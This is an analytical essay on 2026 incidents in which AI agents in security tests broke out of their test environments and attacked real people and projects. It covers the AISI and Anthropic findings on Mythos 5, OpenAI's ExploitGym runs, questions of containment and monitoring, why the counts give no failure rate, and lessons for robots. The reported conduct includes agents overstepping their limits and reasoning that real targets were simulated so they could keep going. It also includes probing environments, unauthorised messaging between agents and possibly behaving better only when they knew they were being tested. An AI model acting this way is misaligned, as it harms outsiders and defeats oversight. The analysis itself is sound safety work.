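In October, AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which recreated the original test in a simulation to investigate why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. The model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

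The researchers also edited the model's summary of its work so far to make clear that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not reduce the rate of attacks, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The model often justified itself by wrongly concluding that the person was simulated, but it never gave a bad argument that a target was real. Ordinary confusion should produce some errors in both directions, so the model seems to have reached its conclusions partly because they allowed it to continue.

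These results weaken Anthropic's original explanation. In July, Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models had arguably been reasonable to believe the prompt. That is plausible for the early part of each run. It is less convincing for a model that continues after someone has corrected its false belief, although the correction came in a different test.

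The edits changed a fact about the target but did not add a ban, so by themselves they do not show how Mythos 5 would have responded to an explicit instruction to leave outsiders alone.

### Containment, instructions or training

The agents were able to reach outsiders because they were poorly contained. In OpenAI's retrospective tests, its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. However, the company had improved that monitoring with knowledge of what happened, so the result overstates how well it would have worked at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company also failed to act on several earlier warning signs.

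But models also behaved differently in the same environment, which containment does not explain. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions at AISI, though it accounted for only 43 of the 122 runs. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, by Kumari, reports that Anthropic restarted the AISI run from one point in the transcript with Mythos 5 and three other models. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of its replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for the others.

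The evidence for poor specification comes mostly from impossible tasks. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in messages to one another. Agents with no legitimate way to succeed evidently had more reason to look for an illegitimate one. At AISI, mistakes in some prompts led agents to believe that no solution existed within the task's scope. But agents there also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

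Training that rewards completed tasks could explain why agents kept going when they should have stopped. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the test environment and unauthorised messages between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. The training reinforced some of this behaviour, which the company says may have contributed to what the model did later. The rise suggests a link, but it does not show what would have happened with different rewards. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to examine whether the behaviour stems from particular training.

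Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this reflects better training or the models' awareness of being tested. If it is awareness, the improvement might disappear in ordinary use.

The three explanations are compatible. The agents needed a way out and a reason to look for one, and they had to continue where a careful person would have stopped. Researchers could measure the separate effects in a closed simulation by giving several models both solvable and impossible tasks, with and without an explicit ban on leaving the simulated network. In a related test that OpenAI created after the incident, a model's tendency to attack infrastructure while working on ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it had ChatGPT's standard instructions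 and surrounding software. The test changed the instructions and the software together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

Containment should come first because it does not require knowing the cause. AISI (2026) likewise concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

Much of this evidence comes from the organisations whose tests went wrong. Wijk and colleagues are more independent, but they spent only six days at OpenAI and relied on often unreliable AI agents to analyse the transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR has a separate inquiry into the hacking incidents. Its November 2026 report on Anthropic covers how AI speeds up the company's research, not these incidents, as The Indian Express' *How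 is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains.

### Why the incidents give no failure rate

It is tempting to divide the number of bad runs by the total:

| Runs | Bad runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's review | 6 of 141,006 | 0.004 per cent |
| AISI, all models | 10 of 122 | 8 per cent |
| AISI, Mythos 5 only | 9 of 43 | 21 per cent |

The second figure is nearly 2,000 times the first, mainly because the two sets of runs have little in common. Anthropic's review covered many kinds of test, while AISI's runs all involved one hard challenge with an open connection. Both organisations had switched off safeguards that the public models have. The 83 per cent from the replays is higher still because the replays began at a point from which Mythos 5 was known to have gone on to attack.

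The runs were not independent either. At AISI, later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. At OpenAI, one agent's message board attracted hundreds of others, so 700 attackers should not be counted as 700 separate decisions to break a rule.

Some incidents may also be missing from the counts. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the intrusion. To estimate a rate for ordinary use, researchers would need to know how often agents meet a limit they could cross, and what they do each time. The Cruise collision likewise shows that the taxi's software could misread a crash in this way, but a single crash can't show how often it would.

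### Robots and software agents

The taxi caused an irreversible injury within seconds by carrying out the manoeuvre its software prescribed for a different kind of crash, not by trying to get around a limit. In the 2026 incidents, software agents crossed limits in pursuit of a task, but no robot took part, so the incidents are not evidence that robots evade their rules. They do give a reason to test robots whose plans come from similar language models, since a planner that treats real people as simulated would be far more dangerous if it controlled a robot.

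Stopping also has different consequences for software agents and robots. An agent that abandons a hacking exercise harms no one, so "if in doubt, stop" is an excellent rule for it. A robot can cause harm by stopping in the wrong place. The taxi should have stayed where it was, but a car that stalls on a railway crossing should move if it can. A robot's rule for doubtful cases therefore has to depend on its surroundings, which it may also have misread.

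Software enforces many of a robot's limits too. If the program that plans a hospital robot's route can also reach the network that controls the doors, a locked door is only as secure as that network. A raised step outside the linen room would still keep the robot out, because it can't be removed over the network.

Impossible tasks are a risk for both robots and software agents. A robot that has to deliver a sample by four o'clock may find the laboratory locked. If its software counts only deliveries as successes, the robot has an incentive to find another way in. The hospital could reduce that incentive by also counting it as a success when the robot reports the locked door and returns the sample to the ward.
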